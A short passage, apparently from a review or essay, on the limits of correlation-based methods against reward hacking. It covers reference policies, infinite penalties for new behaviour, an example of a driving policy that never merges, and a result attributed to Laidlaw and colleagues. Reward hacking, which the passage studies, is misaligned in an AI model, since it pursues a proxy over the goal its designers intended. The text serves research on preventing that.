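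The correlation-based methods also depend on the reference policy, which must at least occasionally do everything the improved policy will do, because the penalty for entirely new behaviour is infinite. A driving policy that never merges therefore can't serve as the reference for an agent that has to learn to merge. Laidlaw and colleagues show that if the reference policy is close to optimal, a policy that passes their test is at least as close, but a designer who already has a near-optimal reference policy has little to gain from training on the proxy.
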